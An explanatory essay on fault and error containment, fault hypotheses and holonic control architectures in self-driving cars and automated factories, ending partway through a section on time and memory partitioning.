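# Hierarchical fault containment and defined interfaces in safety-critical autonomous systems

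## What does it mean to contain a fault?

Fault containment is a design practice in which engineers divide a machine into self-contained units, so that when one breaks, the others keep working. Aircraft designers traditionally did this by keeping functions physically apart. The autopilot and autothrottle, for example, each had their own computers and exchanged little data. *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 2001) explains that this separation was a strong barrier to faults but expensive, and that designers began to put several functions on shared computers and networks. When functions share hardware, engineers have to separate them by design, building protective boundaries around the units and defining interfaces, the points at which units exchange data.

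Faults are harder to contain in an autonomous machine because no human operator stands by to correct it, and because some of its units are learned, meaning that engineers trained them on examples instead of writing out rules. The units normally form a hierarchy. A braking system, for example, is both a whole that contains valves and a part of the car. Some authors call such a unit a holon.

One example is a car that drives itself on a motorway at Level 4 of the driving automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It drives without human supervision, but only within a stated operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A sensing unit turns camera and radar signals into a list of objects and distances. A planning unit chooses a path and a speed, a checking unit judges whether the plan is safe,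 and a braking unit acts on the wheels. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although the three words mean much the same in everyday speech. They mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event at the boundary of a unit, when the service that others receive from it departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the unit that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

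Suppose that the sensing unit stores the distance to the vehicle ahead in whole metres, as seven binary digits, enough to count to 127. The fault is that the memory cell for the leading digit, worth 64, has worn out and always reads one. While the car follows a lorry at 100 metres, the fault is dormant, because the digit should be one anyway. When the car closes to 63 metres, the digit should be zero, but the cell still reads one, so the stored distance is 127 metres. The fault is now active and has produced an error. The error spreads inside the unit when the program subtracts successive distances to get the closing speed and computes that the lorry is pulling away. The sensing unit fails when it sends these figures to the planning unit.

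This failure is an external fault for the planning unit, and the sequence starts again there. The unit receives a wrong input, builds a wrong internal picture of the road, and produces a plan to hold speed, so the braking unit receives no command to slow down. The sequence also repeats up the hierarchy, because the failure of a part is a fault in the whole that contains it.

A fault does not always lead to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the program may overwrite a wrong value before using it, or the system may have redundancy, such as a second sensor whose reading overrides the bad one. Containment is the deliberate attempt to break the chain from fault to failure at a boundary.

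### Fault containment and error containment

The basic element of such a design is the fault-containment region, a part of the system that a single fault can disable as a whole without directly disabling any other part. *A design approach for ultrareliable real-time systems* (Harper, Alger and Lala, 1991) defines it as a region that operates correctly despite any logical or electrical fault outside it, and whose own faults cannot make hardware outside it fail. To come close to this, designers give each region its own power supply and clock, insulate it electrically, and place the regions apart, because a fire or a collision destroys everything in one place.

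How far to take the separation is disputed and depends partly on cost. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, treats a whole chip as one region, however many units its circuit diagram shows, because everything on it shares the same silicon, power and earthing. On this view, a checking unit on the same chip as the unit it checks offers no independent protection. Rushby reports that full separation is usual only in aircraft, and that car makers commonly accept small compromises, such as putting a protective circuit on the same chip as the interface it guards. He accepts this if the makers can show that the lost independence matters only for faults that are harmless, extremely rare or tolerated by some other mechanism, which is hard to show for a car with no driver.

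Now suppose the separation is perfect. The sensing unit has its own box, power supply and clock, and the worn memory cell damages nothing outside that unit. The undamaged planning unit still receives the figure of 127 metres and still plans to hold speed, so the car hits the lorry even though the fault was contained.

Error containment keeps a failed unit's wrong data or mistimed messages from corrupting other units. It requires a detector between sender and receiver. Kopetz places the detector in a different fault-containment region from the unit it watches, because a fault that corrupts the data could otherwise disable the detector too. Timing errors are easier to catch than value errors. On a network with a fixed timetable, a device called a guardian can block any message sent outside its slot without checking the content. Detecting a wrong value requires knowledge of the application.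 A checking unit could reject data showing a lorry's distance jumping from 64 to 127 metres between two readings. But if the lorry had just changed lanes 36 metres ahead, the faulty first reading would be 100 metres, and there would be no jump to detect.

### Ways of failing

How hard an error is to contain depends on how the unit fails. A unit that fails silently delivers nothing, while one that fails erratically keeps sending output with the wrong content at the wrong times. An extreme case is the "babbling idiot", a unit that transmits constantly and so blocks the network for all the others. The worn memory cell causes a less conspicuous failure, in which each message arrives on time and in the right format and only the content is wrong.

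In a Byzantine failure, a unit may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different information to different receivers. (Some authors, including Avižienis and colleagues, use the term only for this inconsistent case.) Something as ordinary as a weak signal can cause one. Kopetz describes a car with electronic brakes in which a brake command is slightly too late or too low in voltage to meet its specification. Each wheel's receiver must accept every signal within the specified range, but real receivers also accept signals somewhat outside it, by different margins. The two left wheels register the command and brake but the two right wheels do not, so the car turns even though every receiver meets its specification. Rushby says people have observed such failures in several systems that they monitored closely enough, though some engineers dismiss them as a theorist's invention.

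The way units fail also settles how many of them a designer must buy. To survive *k* failures, *k* + 1 units are enough if every failed unit goes silent, since one is still working. If a failed unit may send a wrong value, but sends the same value to everyone, the working units must outvote the failed ones, and that takes 2*k* + 1. Arbitrary failure takes 3*k* + 1. For a single failure the numbers are two, three and four. The four may seem extravagant, so let three units A, B and C try to agree on whether to brake, and let A send "brake" to B and "do not brake" to C. When B and C exchange what they received, B holds one message from A and a contrary report of it from C, and nothing in the two shows whether A or C has failed. A fourth unit supplies the majority. For the problem of keeping clocks in step, Rushby gives a condition that covers mixtures of failures:

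*n* > 3*a* + 2*s* + *m*

Here *n* is the number of units, *a* is the number of arbitrary failures, *s* is the number of failures that look the same to all observers, and *m* is the number of failures that other units reliably detect (silence is the usual example).

A design that depends on hardware falling silent when it fails has to enforce that silence, although designers would like to avoid the expense. Kopetz summarises experiments in which researchers injected faults into working hardware. Units without any detector of timing errors produced roughly fifty silent failures for every one that was not silent. He offers this ratio as an order of magnitude, but it is enough to show that hardware does not always fall silent by itself.

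### Fail-operational design

Many machines stay safe if a failed controller stops sending output. If the controller of an industrial press fails, for example, a relay cuts the power and the press stops, so nobody gets hurt. Engineers call a unit fail-silent if it stops sending output when it fails, and a system fail-safe if it then reaches a safe state.

A car at speed is different, because the safe state has to be a state of the car and not of its computer. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) credits Kopetz with this distinction. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car that slows at a comfortable three metres per second squared needs about eleven seconds and 185 metres to stop. The road may bend in that distance, and stopping in the middle lane is not safe either, so something has to keep steering and braking after the failure.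 In an ordinary car the driver does this, but Stolte and colleagues note that from Level 4 upwards the driver can no longer serve as the fallback. *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) argues that existing safety standards assume the machine can reach a safe state or a person can take over, and that this assumption fails for highly autonomous machines.

The motorway car therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning it must keep providing essential service after a failure. Stolte and colleagues found that publications differ on how much service is essential. Some require full, unchanged performance, while others require only a core function that lasts until the vehicle reaches a defined state. The weaker meaning is more realistic here. If the planning unit fails, the car needs a fallback unit that can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop on the hard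 shoulder, but it does not need to finish its journey.

A fail-operational car can consist of fail-silent parts. If it has two planning units in separate fault-containment regions, one can continue when the other goes silent, whereas a car with a single planning unit would lose the planning function.

### The fault hypothesis

Two fail-silent planning units can tolerate one failure, but not two at once or one unit that keeps sending bad plans. Any claim of containment depends on conditions like these. Designers write them down in a fault hypothesis, which states which faults the system must tolerate, how many, and how often. Kopetz calls it the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system and gives it five headings. His example is the Time-Triggered Architecture, a network design for cars and aircraft that he and his colleagues developed.

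| Heading | What the designers state | Entry for the Time-Triggered Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of failure | Which parts fail together | Each computer on the network is one fault-containment region |
| Failure modes | How a failed unit may behave | A computer may fail in any way; a communication channel may lose messages but cannot create them |
| Frequency | How often each kind of failure occurs | For a chip, permanent failure less than once in 10 million hours on average; passing silent failure less than once in 1,000 hours |
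| Detection | How the system detects a failure, and how quickly | The computers keep a shared record of which of them are working |
| Recovery | How long it takes to repair corrupted data | Two rounds of the network's timetable after a single failure |

With the hypothesis in place, Rushby splits the safety argument into two tasks. Designers must prove a theorem of the form "enough nonfaulty components implies correct operation", and a statistical analysis must show that enough components will stay nonfaulty. The analysis relies on the assumption that regions fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which several units fail from one shared cause such as a design error or the weather, makes that assumption false, and the theorem is then still true but no longer useful. The dependability of even a perfectly built system therefore depends on how well the hypothesis matches the world, which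 engineers call assumption coverage.

No system can tolerate an unlimited number of hardware faults (Reghenzani, 2023), so some faults will always fall outside the fault hypothesis. Designers can still plan for them. Kopetz asks for a "never-give-up" strategy for rare events, such as an electrical disturbance that stops all communication and several computers at once. The usual remedy is to restart the network. According to Rushby, there are about 10 milliseconds to do this, during which the car travels 33 centimetres, before the controlled machine may go out of control.

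### Learned components

Rushby's hypothesis covers only physical faults, and he leaves it to certification to show that there are no design faults. This is reasonable when every function has written requirements that an inspector can compare with the code. It also reflects the limits of redundancy. Identical copies of a unit protect against worn memory cells, because hardware mostly wears out at different times in different places, but they do not protect against a reproducible design fault, which is present in every copy.

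The program in the sensing unit could instead be a neural network trained on pictures of roads. With the sun low and a pale trailer across the lane, the network might output a clear road even though no memory cell has worn out, the code matches its specification, and the arithmetic runs as intended. Hugues and Cancila explain that training data define most such functions, so there is no complete set of requirements to check the output against.

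This counts as a failure under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, who judge a system against its intended function rather than its written specification. If a service meets its specification but is still unacceptable, the specification is at fault. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. These definitions still apply to a trained component, but the fault now lies somewhere in the training data or the choice of training objective, and nobody can find it by inspecting the component.

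The protections described so far do little against a wrong output from a neural network. The message arrives on time, in the right format and identical for all receivers, so a guardian lets it through. Three copies of the network, in separate regions with separate power supplies, send the same wrong answer, and the voter accepts it. The fault hypothesis must also state how often such errors occur, which is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate a memory cell's hourly failure rate by testing many cells, but a network's error rate depends on how often the vehicle meets conditions that the training missed. Such conditions, like low sun or fog, affect every copy at once.

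*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists as open problems that learned models lack formal guarantees, may perform poorly in unseen conditions, and learn from data with few examples of rare dangerous situations. It also warns that errors and delays from a network spread through the control loop even when each component looks correct on its own. For example, a small error in distance changes the braking, which changes the next distance, and so on.

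Designers can deal with errors in a neural network's estimates by assuming a bound on them. If *x* is the true state of the vehicle, the network delivers an estimate *x* + *e*, and the designers assume that *e* always lies within a known set *E*. They then compute every state the vehicle could reach for any error in *E*, and accept the design only if all of them are safe. Ranjbar and colleagues tried this in a simulator of a small racing car whose networks shared one graphics processor. The car stayed closer to its intended path when larger networks estimated the quantities that mattered most to safety, such as its sideways position on the track, than it did with a larger computing budget that was poorly divided. *E* is in effect a fault hypothesis for a learned unit, and like any fault hypothesis it is valid only where its assumptions are true. Such a set is plausible for a distance that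 is wrong by a metre or two, but a bound on distance errors does not cover a trailer that is missing from the list of objects, because that trailer has no estimated distance.

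## What do holons add to an ordinary hierarchy of modules?

Engineers built machines with units inside units, like the motorway car, long before anyone called the pieces holons. Holonic designs also let each piece make some decisions itself and let the pieces rearrange their relations when one breaks. The case that this makes a system more dependable rests partly on an old argument for hierarchy and partly on experiments, nearly all in factories and warehouses.

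### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates the case for modular hierarchies with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so when he takes a call he loses everything he has put together so far. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses fewer than ten steps of work.

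Suppose that the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, so that a step succeeds with probability *q* = 0.99. Let *E*ₙ be the expected number of steps to reach *n* successes in a row. To get there, the watchmaker has to reach *n* − 1 successes and then take one more step, after which he starts again with probability 1 − *q*. This gives

*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*ₙ

and, since *E*₀ is zero,

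*E*ₙ = (*q*⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − *q*)

For Tempus, *n* is 1,000, and he needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. For Hora, *n* is 10, and each assembly takes about 10.6 steps. Each of his watches requires 111 assemblies (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,170 steps. Hora is therefore nearly 2,000 times as fast.

Simon's own estimate of the ratio was about 4,000. He compared how often each man must start an assembly and multiplied by the work each loses when interrupted, 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora. But about nine in ten of Hora's assemblies are never interrupted and take the full ten steps, so his average attempt takes 9.6 steps, not five. Simon's argument still holds after this correction, which halves the ratio.

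The advantage depends on frequent interruptions. If a call came only once in 10,000 parts, Tempus would need about 1,052 steps and Hora about 1,111, because Hora must make extra joins.

Simon used the parable to explain why complex things that evolve, or that people build up gradually, tend to be hierarchies. His argument is about assembly and does not carry over to operation. The two finished watches contain the same 1,000 parts, and if every part is necessary, one broken gear stops either watch. The parable also assumes that an interruption never damages a finished subassembly and that a finished subassembly never passes anything harmful to its neighbour. The sensing unit with the worn memory cell breaks the second assumption when it sends a wrong distance.

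Simon's idea of near decomposability, from the same paper, is closer to fault containment. A system is nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem interact strongly, while the subsystems interact only weakly with one another. A disturbance inside one subsystem then has little immediate effect on the rest. The car's sensing and planning units do not have this property, because the planning unit needs fresh distances many times a second, and drawing a module boundary between them does not weaken that dependence.

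### Koestler's holon

The writer Arthur Koestler coined the word "holon" in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), from the Greek *holos*, meaning whole, and the ending *-on*, which suggests a part. A holon is a self-contained whole in relation to its own parts and a part of something larger. A hierarchy of holons is a holarchy. Koestler also retold Simon's parable, and some later works attribute it to him, including *Holon Programming Model* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2024).

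Koestler held that every holon has two opposed tendencies, to preserve its own identity and way of working (self-assertion) and to function as part of the larger whole (integration). The car's braking unit has both. Its anti-lock controller releases the pressure on any wheel that is about to lock on ice, even if the planning unit has commanded full braking. But the planning unit decides when to slow down and sets the braking unit's target. A unit would disregard sound commands if it were too self-assertive and carry out harmful ones if it were too integrated.

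Factory engineers turned the idea of a holon into a specification. *Evolution of holonic control architectures towards Industry 4.0* (Cardin, Derigent and Trentesaux, 2018) describes a holon as a unit that communicates and decides, and that usually joins a physical part, such as a machine, to a digital one. The paper defines deciding as reducing a set of possibilities, so a holon's autonomy is the size of the set it may choose from. A higher-level holon can enlarge or shrink that set during operation. Before a maintenance job, for example, a supervisor can remove a machine from the list that products may choose from. This is the main difference from an ordinary module, whose designer normally fixes its role and freedom of choice in advance.

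None of this makes a holon a fault-containment region, since two holons that decide independently may still be programs on the same chip.

### Who may command whom

Holonic designs lie between two older arrangements, hierarchies and fully decentralised designs. Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2025) contrast these two in *LLM-Enhanced Holonic Architecture for Self-Adaptive System of Systems*. They call the decentralised designs heterarchical, while others call them peer-to-peer. Decentralised designs have no single point of failure, but they may give poor or unpredictable results overall.

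| Arrangement | Who may command whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy | Each unit commands the units directly below it, and they do as commanded | If a unit fails, everything below it is left without commands |
| Holarchy | A whole commands its parts, and each part chooses how to comply within set limits | The right balance between local freedom and central authority is hard to find |
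| Peer-to-peer | No unit commands another, and units agree through offers or votes | No unit is responsible for the overall result |

These labels overlap in practice. Cardin and colleagues count PROSIS as a holonic architecture, although no holon in it ranks above any other, so a reader cannot tell from the word "holonic" alone which holons, if any, control the others.

Pazzi (2013) presents a stricter version of the holarchy in *Systems of Systems Modeled by a Hierarchical Part-Whole State-Based Formalism*. The whole's program may refer to the interfaces of its parts, but a part's program contains no reference to the whole it belongs to. The whole sends commands down to its parts, and a part can influence the whole only by sending notifications up. The whole's program determines how to respond to them.

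Pazzi illustrates the rule with air traffic control. An aeroplane's engine overheats and notifies the aeroplane's control system. That system commands the engine to reduce power and notifies air traffic control, which it may not command. Air traffic control orders a second aeroplane to abort its landing, waits for the acknowledgement, and then directs the first to the free runway. This works without the engine having any information about runways or either aeroplane having any about the other.

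*From the Internet of Things to Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pazzi and Pellicciari, 2017) applies the same rule to an automated railway car with a door and an engine. If a passenger opens the door by hand while the car is moving, the door signals that it is open. The car's controller then switches the engine off, enters a fail-safe state and notifies any larger system that the car belongs to. The door's program does not refer to the engine or the car, so a designer can reuse it elsewhere without rewriting it.

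The rule also makes some safety checks much smaller. Pazzi's example is a crossing where a farm road meets a main road, with a traffic light on each. In a peer-to-peer design, each light's program has to contain requests to the other light, and the farm light needs a special waiting state while the main road clears. To show that both lights are never green together, an engineer has to explore how the two programs interact. In the part-whole design the lights exchange no messages, and a crossroads controller commands both. For each state of the controller the designer works out which combinations of lights are possible:

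sem(*B*) = ⋃ transf(sem(*A*) ∩ *C*, *l*)

Here sem(*A*) is the set of combinations possible while the controller is in state *A*, *C* is the condition for moving from *A* to *B*, *l* is the list of commands that the controller sends during that move, and transf gives the combinations that result from those commands. The union covers every transition into *B*. Starting from the known initial combination, the designer gets four controller states with one combination each. The main and farm lights are green and red, yellow and red, red and green, or red and yellow. The two lights are never green at the same time, and the designer can build the crossing into a larger system without repeating this check.

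The proof assumes that the lights behave as their interfaces describe. If the main light sticks on green while its electronics report that it has stopped the traffic, the controller turns the farm light green as well. Pazzi's rule removes one way a failed part can do harm, since a broken door cannot command an engine. It does not address false notifications, which are the same problem as the sensing unit's wrong distance. It also leaves the whole as powerful as in any strict hierarchy, so a failed whole can send harmful commands to every part.

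### One breakdown in two architectures

PROSA, which Hendrik Van Brussel and colleagues published in 1998, is the reference design for most later holonic control systems. Its name comes from its types of holon. A product holon holds the knowledge of how to make a type of product, a resource holon represents a machine and what it can do, an order holon manages the production of one item, and staff holons give advice.

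Suppose a factory makes brake housings for the motorway car and has two drilling machines, A and B. It handles an order for one housing as follows.

1. The order holon obtains the recipe from the product holon, which is to mill, drill and inspect.
2. It requests drilling time from both resource holons. Machine A is free in five minutes and machine B in twenty, so it books A.
3. The spindle of machine A breaks, and A's resource holon cancels the booking.
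4. The order holon repeats its request, receives an offer only from B, and books B. The product holon plays no part in this, because the recipe does not depend on the choice of machine.

The housing is about fifteen minutes late and the rest of the factory carries on. Nobody had to write a rule for A breaking down. Cardin and colleagues give a related example of what they call emergent behaviour. Products move as if working machines attracted them and broken ones repelled them, so they avoid a broken machine and return to it after the repair, although no programmer spelled out that sequence. How far designers can rely on emergence is a separate question.

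The weakness of this arrangement is that each order holon manages only one item. If twenty orders lose their bookings at once, all twenty may join the queue at B on a first-come, first-served basis, with the urgent ones at the back. ADACOR, which Paulo Leitão and Francisco Restivo published in 2006, addresses this by adding supervisor holons. In normal operation it is a hierarchy, in which a supervisor computes an optimised schedule for both drilling machines and the machines' holons follow it.

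When machine A breaks, its holon sends a signal that spreads from holon to holon, a mechanism modelled on ants' scent trails. The holons that receive it reorganise and stop depending on the supervisor's schedule. The task holons, ADACOR's version of order holons, then arrange drilling directly with B. Production continues without waiting for a new plan, though probably less efficiently than under a good one. After the disturbance, the supervisor issues a new schedule and the system returns to its hierarchy.

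In both architectures, recovery begins when a machine reports that it has stopped. If A instead keeps running, drills every hole a millimetre off centre and reports success, no holon cancels a booking and no signal spreads. The faulty housings go on to inspection, which finds them only if it measures the position of the holes. This kind of rerouting handles failures that machines report, and a separate detector has to find the others.

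Time is the other obstacle to using these methods in a vehicle. A factory can take a minute to exchange offers, but a car at 120 kilometres per hour covers about 170 metres in five seconds. Any negotiation over which unit takes control would therefore need a guaranteed and very short time limit.

### Detecting faults by vote

Some recent research makes local units responsible for detecting faults as well. In 2022, a research group in Portugal and Brazil proposed a holonic architecture in which each unit detects, diagnoses and recovers from its own faults and collaborates with others. The group used an experimental case study to illustrate how the approach might be applied. It has since published measurements, but for a design that is no longer a hierarchy.

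In *Collaborative fault tolerance for cyber–physical systems*, Piardi, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) used a model warehouse with five storage racks. Each rack had a temperature and humidity sensor and its own small computer running a software agent, a program that can act and communicate by itself. The researchers trained a classifier for each agent on four hours of data from one sensor, with bursts of random noise added to imitate a damaged sensor. If an agent was less than 85 per cent confident about a reading, it sent the data to the other agents and adopted the majority classification. The researchers compared this method with agents working alone and with a single central classifier trained on the data from all five racks.

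Agents working alone wrongly reported a fault in 26 to 50 per cent of cases when the sensor was healthy. Voting cut this to between 8 and 31 per cent. The central classifier gave false alarms in 14 per cent of cases, a lower rate than four of the five voting agents.

The team measured performance on data with injected noise using the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's reports that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The five agents averaged 0.82 alone and 0.88 with voting, while the central classifier scored 0.97. One agent did slightly worse when it consulted the others.

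Voting helped the local units, but on average the central design detected faults better. Piardi and colleagues argue that their design is still competitive because it is easier to expand and has no single point of failure. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it in either experiment, since they did not switch off the central computer, an agent or the network. They also describe their system as having no centralisation or hierarchy, so it is evidence for collaboration among peers more than for a holarchy.

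A companion paper, *Collaborative Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, covers the next stage, identifying the type of fault. Piardi, Costa and colleagues (2025) used twelve racks and injected three kinds of sensor fault (steady drift, constant offset and random noise). They trained five types of classifier and tested each on two data sets. An agent requested a vote from all the others when its confidence fell below 90 per cent.

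Voting raised the average score for every type of classifier, and the improvement was statistically significant in all ten paired comparisons. The average for small neural networks on one data set rose from 79 to 90 per cent, and one agent's score rose from 50 to 93. A few agents lost a point or two. The experiment compared voting only with agents working alone, so it does not show whether a central classifier would again have done better.

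These votes work because each agent learned from a different sensor, so the classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Identical copies of one neural network in a car would not have that advantage, and even separately trained networks may fail together. The experiments measured how well a system recognises a bad sensor, but did not test whether it can recover and keep operating safely afterwards, which the group leaves to future work.

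### Rescheduling a simulated factory

A proposal from Volkswagen and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) comes closer to a true holarchy. *Dependable Cyber-Physical Matrix Production Systems utilizing Holonic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Bartels, Komesker and colleagues, arranges a factory in three levels, with the factory at the top, then stations, then individual machines. Every holon at every level contains the same four kinds of agent. One gathers data, one compares it with the plan, one works out orders for the level below, and one sends them.

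When a holon falls behind its plan, the agent that compares its progress with the plan does nothing if the deviation is small. It starts a local change if the holon can recover by reordering its own work, and sends a request for help to the holon above if local changes are not enough. Machines can therefore correct themselves quickly, while the factory level adjusts the overall plan more slowly. This escalation adds to an ordinary command hierarchy because a local problem reaches the top only when the lower levels cannot solve it.

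The team tested part of the design by simulating a day's production of 200 products, with machines that were available 95 per cent of the time. In the baseline, the factory kept strictly to a central schedule computed in advance. In two alternatives, stations could reassign and reorder jobs using software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. One alternative gave priority to the stations' choices and the other to the schedule.

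| Result | Central schedule only | Stations take priority | Schedule takes priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish all products (seconds) | 13,710 | 12,877 | 13,757 |
| Average lateness of orders (seconds) | 1,524 | 916 | 907 |
| Vehicle use between stations (seconds) | 419,325 | 612,134 | 666,099 |

When the stations had priority, the factory finished about 6 per cent sooner and used its transport vehicles 46 per cent more, and orders were 40 per cent less late. When the schedule had priority, lateness fell just as much, but the day's work took slightly longer than in the baseline. The benefit therefore depended on how much authority the stations had, not just on making decisions locally.

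The baseline was also weak. It followed a plan that assumed machines never fail and did little more than avoid deadlocks, so the simulation mainly compares rescheduling with not rescheduling. A central computer that made a new plan after each breakdown would have been a stronger baseline. Bartels and colleagues argue that a central system takes too long to find the best schedule for such a flexible factory, but they did not measure how a good but not optimal central schedule would perform.

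The paper includes safety in its definition of dependability but reports no safety results. Its dependability score combines several properties, each rated from 0 to 1 at every moment. If *A*ⱼ is the rating of property *j* and *a*ⱼ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the shortfall at that moment is Σ *a*ⱼ(1 − *A*ⱼ), and the score falls as the shortfalls accumulate. The properties are meant to include the system's distance from its safety limits and from its planned output, but the simulation used only the difference in performance. A factory could therefore score well while its vehicles came dangerously close to people, and the extra vehicle traffic is a reason to check for this.

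### Holonic learning and systems of systems

Manjah, Bary and colleagues (2026), in *Holonic Active Distillation for Scalable Multi-Agent Learning in Multi-Sensor Systems*, use a holarchy to train neural networks, not to control machines. The networks process data from large groups of sensors, such as cameras around a city. Small "student" networks at the bottom specialise in one sensor or a few similar ones, and networks higher up train on more varied data. "Teacher" networks, rather than people, label the incoming images.

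Each student runs the other students' networks on its own validation data and records the scores. Students with similar scores have probably learned from similar scenes, so the system merges the closest pairs into groups, then does the same a level up. A new sensor joins the group whose network performs best on its images. Manjah and colleagues added and removed sensors and compared partial reorganisation with complete retraining. They report that the system adapted efficiently when sensors left and returned, and name the gradual drift of the models as an open problem.

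This is evidence of flexibility. A sensor that leaves the network is like a unit that fails silently, which is the easiest kind of failure to handle. The training method may even help spread a harder kind, in which a unit keeps running but gives wrong output. If a teacher network overlooks pale trailers, it labels those images as clear road, and every student trained on its labels can learn the same error. The students then share a cause of failure, even though they look like separate units in the holarchy.

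Less evidence supports holonic "systems of systems", in which the parts are complete systems with their own owners and purposes. In the 2025 design by Ashfaq and colleagues, a passenger requests a journey through a city and the system combines a self-driving car, an air taxi and a second car. Supervisor holons coordinate the vehicles, planner holons divide the journey into stages, task holons manage the stages, and resource holons represent vehicles and people. Each holon uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to interpret requests and make decisions.

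The example only illustrates the design. The paper proposes ways to evaluate it but reports no measurements or fault-injection tests. The supervisor, planner and task holons also may not be independent. If they run on the same language model, one misunderstanding could pass through all three levels without any of them detecting it.

The *Holon Programming Model* of 2024 also rests on a scenario, a rescue operation. Independent systems vote on whether to form a group, and one of them acts as mediator and assigns tasks according to what each can do. If the equipment for a task becomes unavailable, the system halts that task and reschedules it when the equipment returns. This is sensible for a search aircraft on the ground, but a car on the motorway cannot stop steering while it waits for working equipment.

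### The missing view of the whole

Critics of fully decentralised control object that no unit has a view of the whole system. Cardin and colleagues, who are sympathetic to holonic design, call this myopia. Local units lack information about their surroundings and the later consequences of their actions, which can lead to poor results or deadlock, where each unit waits for another. But Cardin and colleagues regard some myopia as necessary, because a unit that had to gather information about everything before acting could no longer react quickly.

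Incomplete information also creates a consistency problem. In *KAPPS*, Hoffmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) design the control system of a factory that rebuilds used products, where many services act at the same time. An action that is valid according to a service's outdated information may be wrong for the actual state of the factory, so they require all services to work from a consistent shared view. A central knowledge store holds this view and rejects physically impossible changes, such as a part jumping between two places that are not adjacent. They demonstrated the design on a modular conveyor system in a laboratory.

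A shared view also has drawbacks. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a distributed system cannot always have strong consistency, system-wide coordination and fast updates together. If every service depends on one store, a wrong entry can cause errors in all of them, so the store needs protection against faults.

The same problem can arise in the motorway car if it has a planning unit and a fallback unit and a damaged cable stops messages between them. Each unit could treat the other as failed and send its own steering commands, or each could treat the other as in control and send none. Both units would be working correctly on the information they have. The Time-Triggered Architecture guards against such disagreements with its shared record of which computers are working.

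Most newer holonic designs are hybrids that try to keep both a global plan and fast local reactions. ADACOR was an early example, and its successor, ADACOR², can find new arrangements during operation instead of switching between a normal state and one disturbed state. In POLLUX (2017), the higher level observes the disturbance and adjusts parameters that widen or narrow the freedom of the units below. ORCA (2014) also combines an optimising scheduler with local reactions. In a factory simulation by Bartels and colleagues, changing only the stations' priority turned a gain in production time into a small loss, which supports the idea that the balance between global planning and local reaction matters.

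According to Cardin and colleagues, hybrid designs such as ADACOR², POLLUX and ORCA guarantee optimal performance in the normal state but not always in degraded mode, when something has broken and local units have more freedom. Degraded mode is also when performance matters most for safety. Cardin and colleagues suggest addressing the problem with formal proofs and a common benchmark.

In a factory, the lack of a guarantee in degraded mode mostly reduces output. In the motorway car, the degraded mode is the minimal risk manoeuvre. The car's designers can let the braking unit set the pressure at each wheel, but they must decide in advance which unit commands the steering and brakes after each failure in the fault hypothesis.

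## How do partitions and timed communication keep a fault inside one unit?

A unit can take over after another fails only if it still has processor time, intact memory and access to the network. A unit with its own computer usually has all three, but giving every function its own computer makes a car heavy and expensive. Vinter, Eriksson and colleagues report in *Experimental Evaluation of the DECOS Fault-Tolerant Communication Layer* that a luxury car in the 2000s already had more than 50 electronic control units and over two kilometres of cable. Car makers therefore followed aircraft makers in putting several functions on one computer. Rushby defines partitioning as the problem of giving such a shared system the protection against spreading faults that separate computers have naturally.

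### Partitions inside one computer

In 1981, Rushby proposed the separation kernel, a small program that runs beneath all the others on a computer and controls which of them runs and what memory each can use. He set the demanding standard that the other programs should behave as they would on separate machines joined only by cables the designer chose. A kernel fails this standard if one program can change another's memory or send it data by a route the designer did not choose.

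Aircraft makers use ARINC 653, an operating system standard that gives each application a partition, which is a protected share of the computer's memory and processor time. Whenever a program reads or writes memory, a circuit in the processor checks the address against a table of what the running partition may use. If a bug makes a map program write to an address that belongs to the planning program, the circuit blocks the write and hands control to the operating system, which can stop or restart the map partition.

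Partitions exchange data only through channels that engineers define before the system runs. In one type of channel, each new message overwrites the last, so a program that sends too often cannot fill the receiver's memory. In the other, messages wait in a fixed-length queue.

The operating system divides processor time by a fixed, repeating schedule. Each partition runs only in its own window, and a hardware timer ends the window whether or not the program has finished. Suppose one processor in the motorway car runs four programs in a 20-millisecond cycle, with the last millisecond in reserve. In one cycle the car approaches a complicated junction, and the map program needs eight milliseconds instead of its usual two.

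| Partition | Window (ms) | Usual work (ms) | In the cycle with the overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tracking | 0–7 | 6 | Finishes at 6 ms |
| Map loading | 7–10 | 2 | Timer stops it at 10 ms with 5 ms of work left |
| Planning | 10–17 | 6 | Finishes at 16 ms |
| Trip recording | 17–19 | 1 | Finishes at 18 ms |

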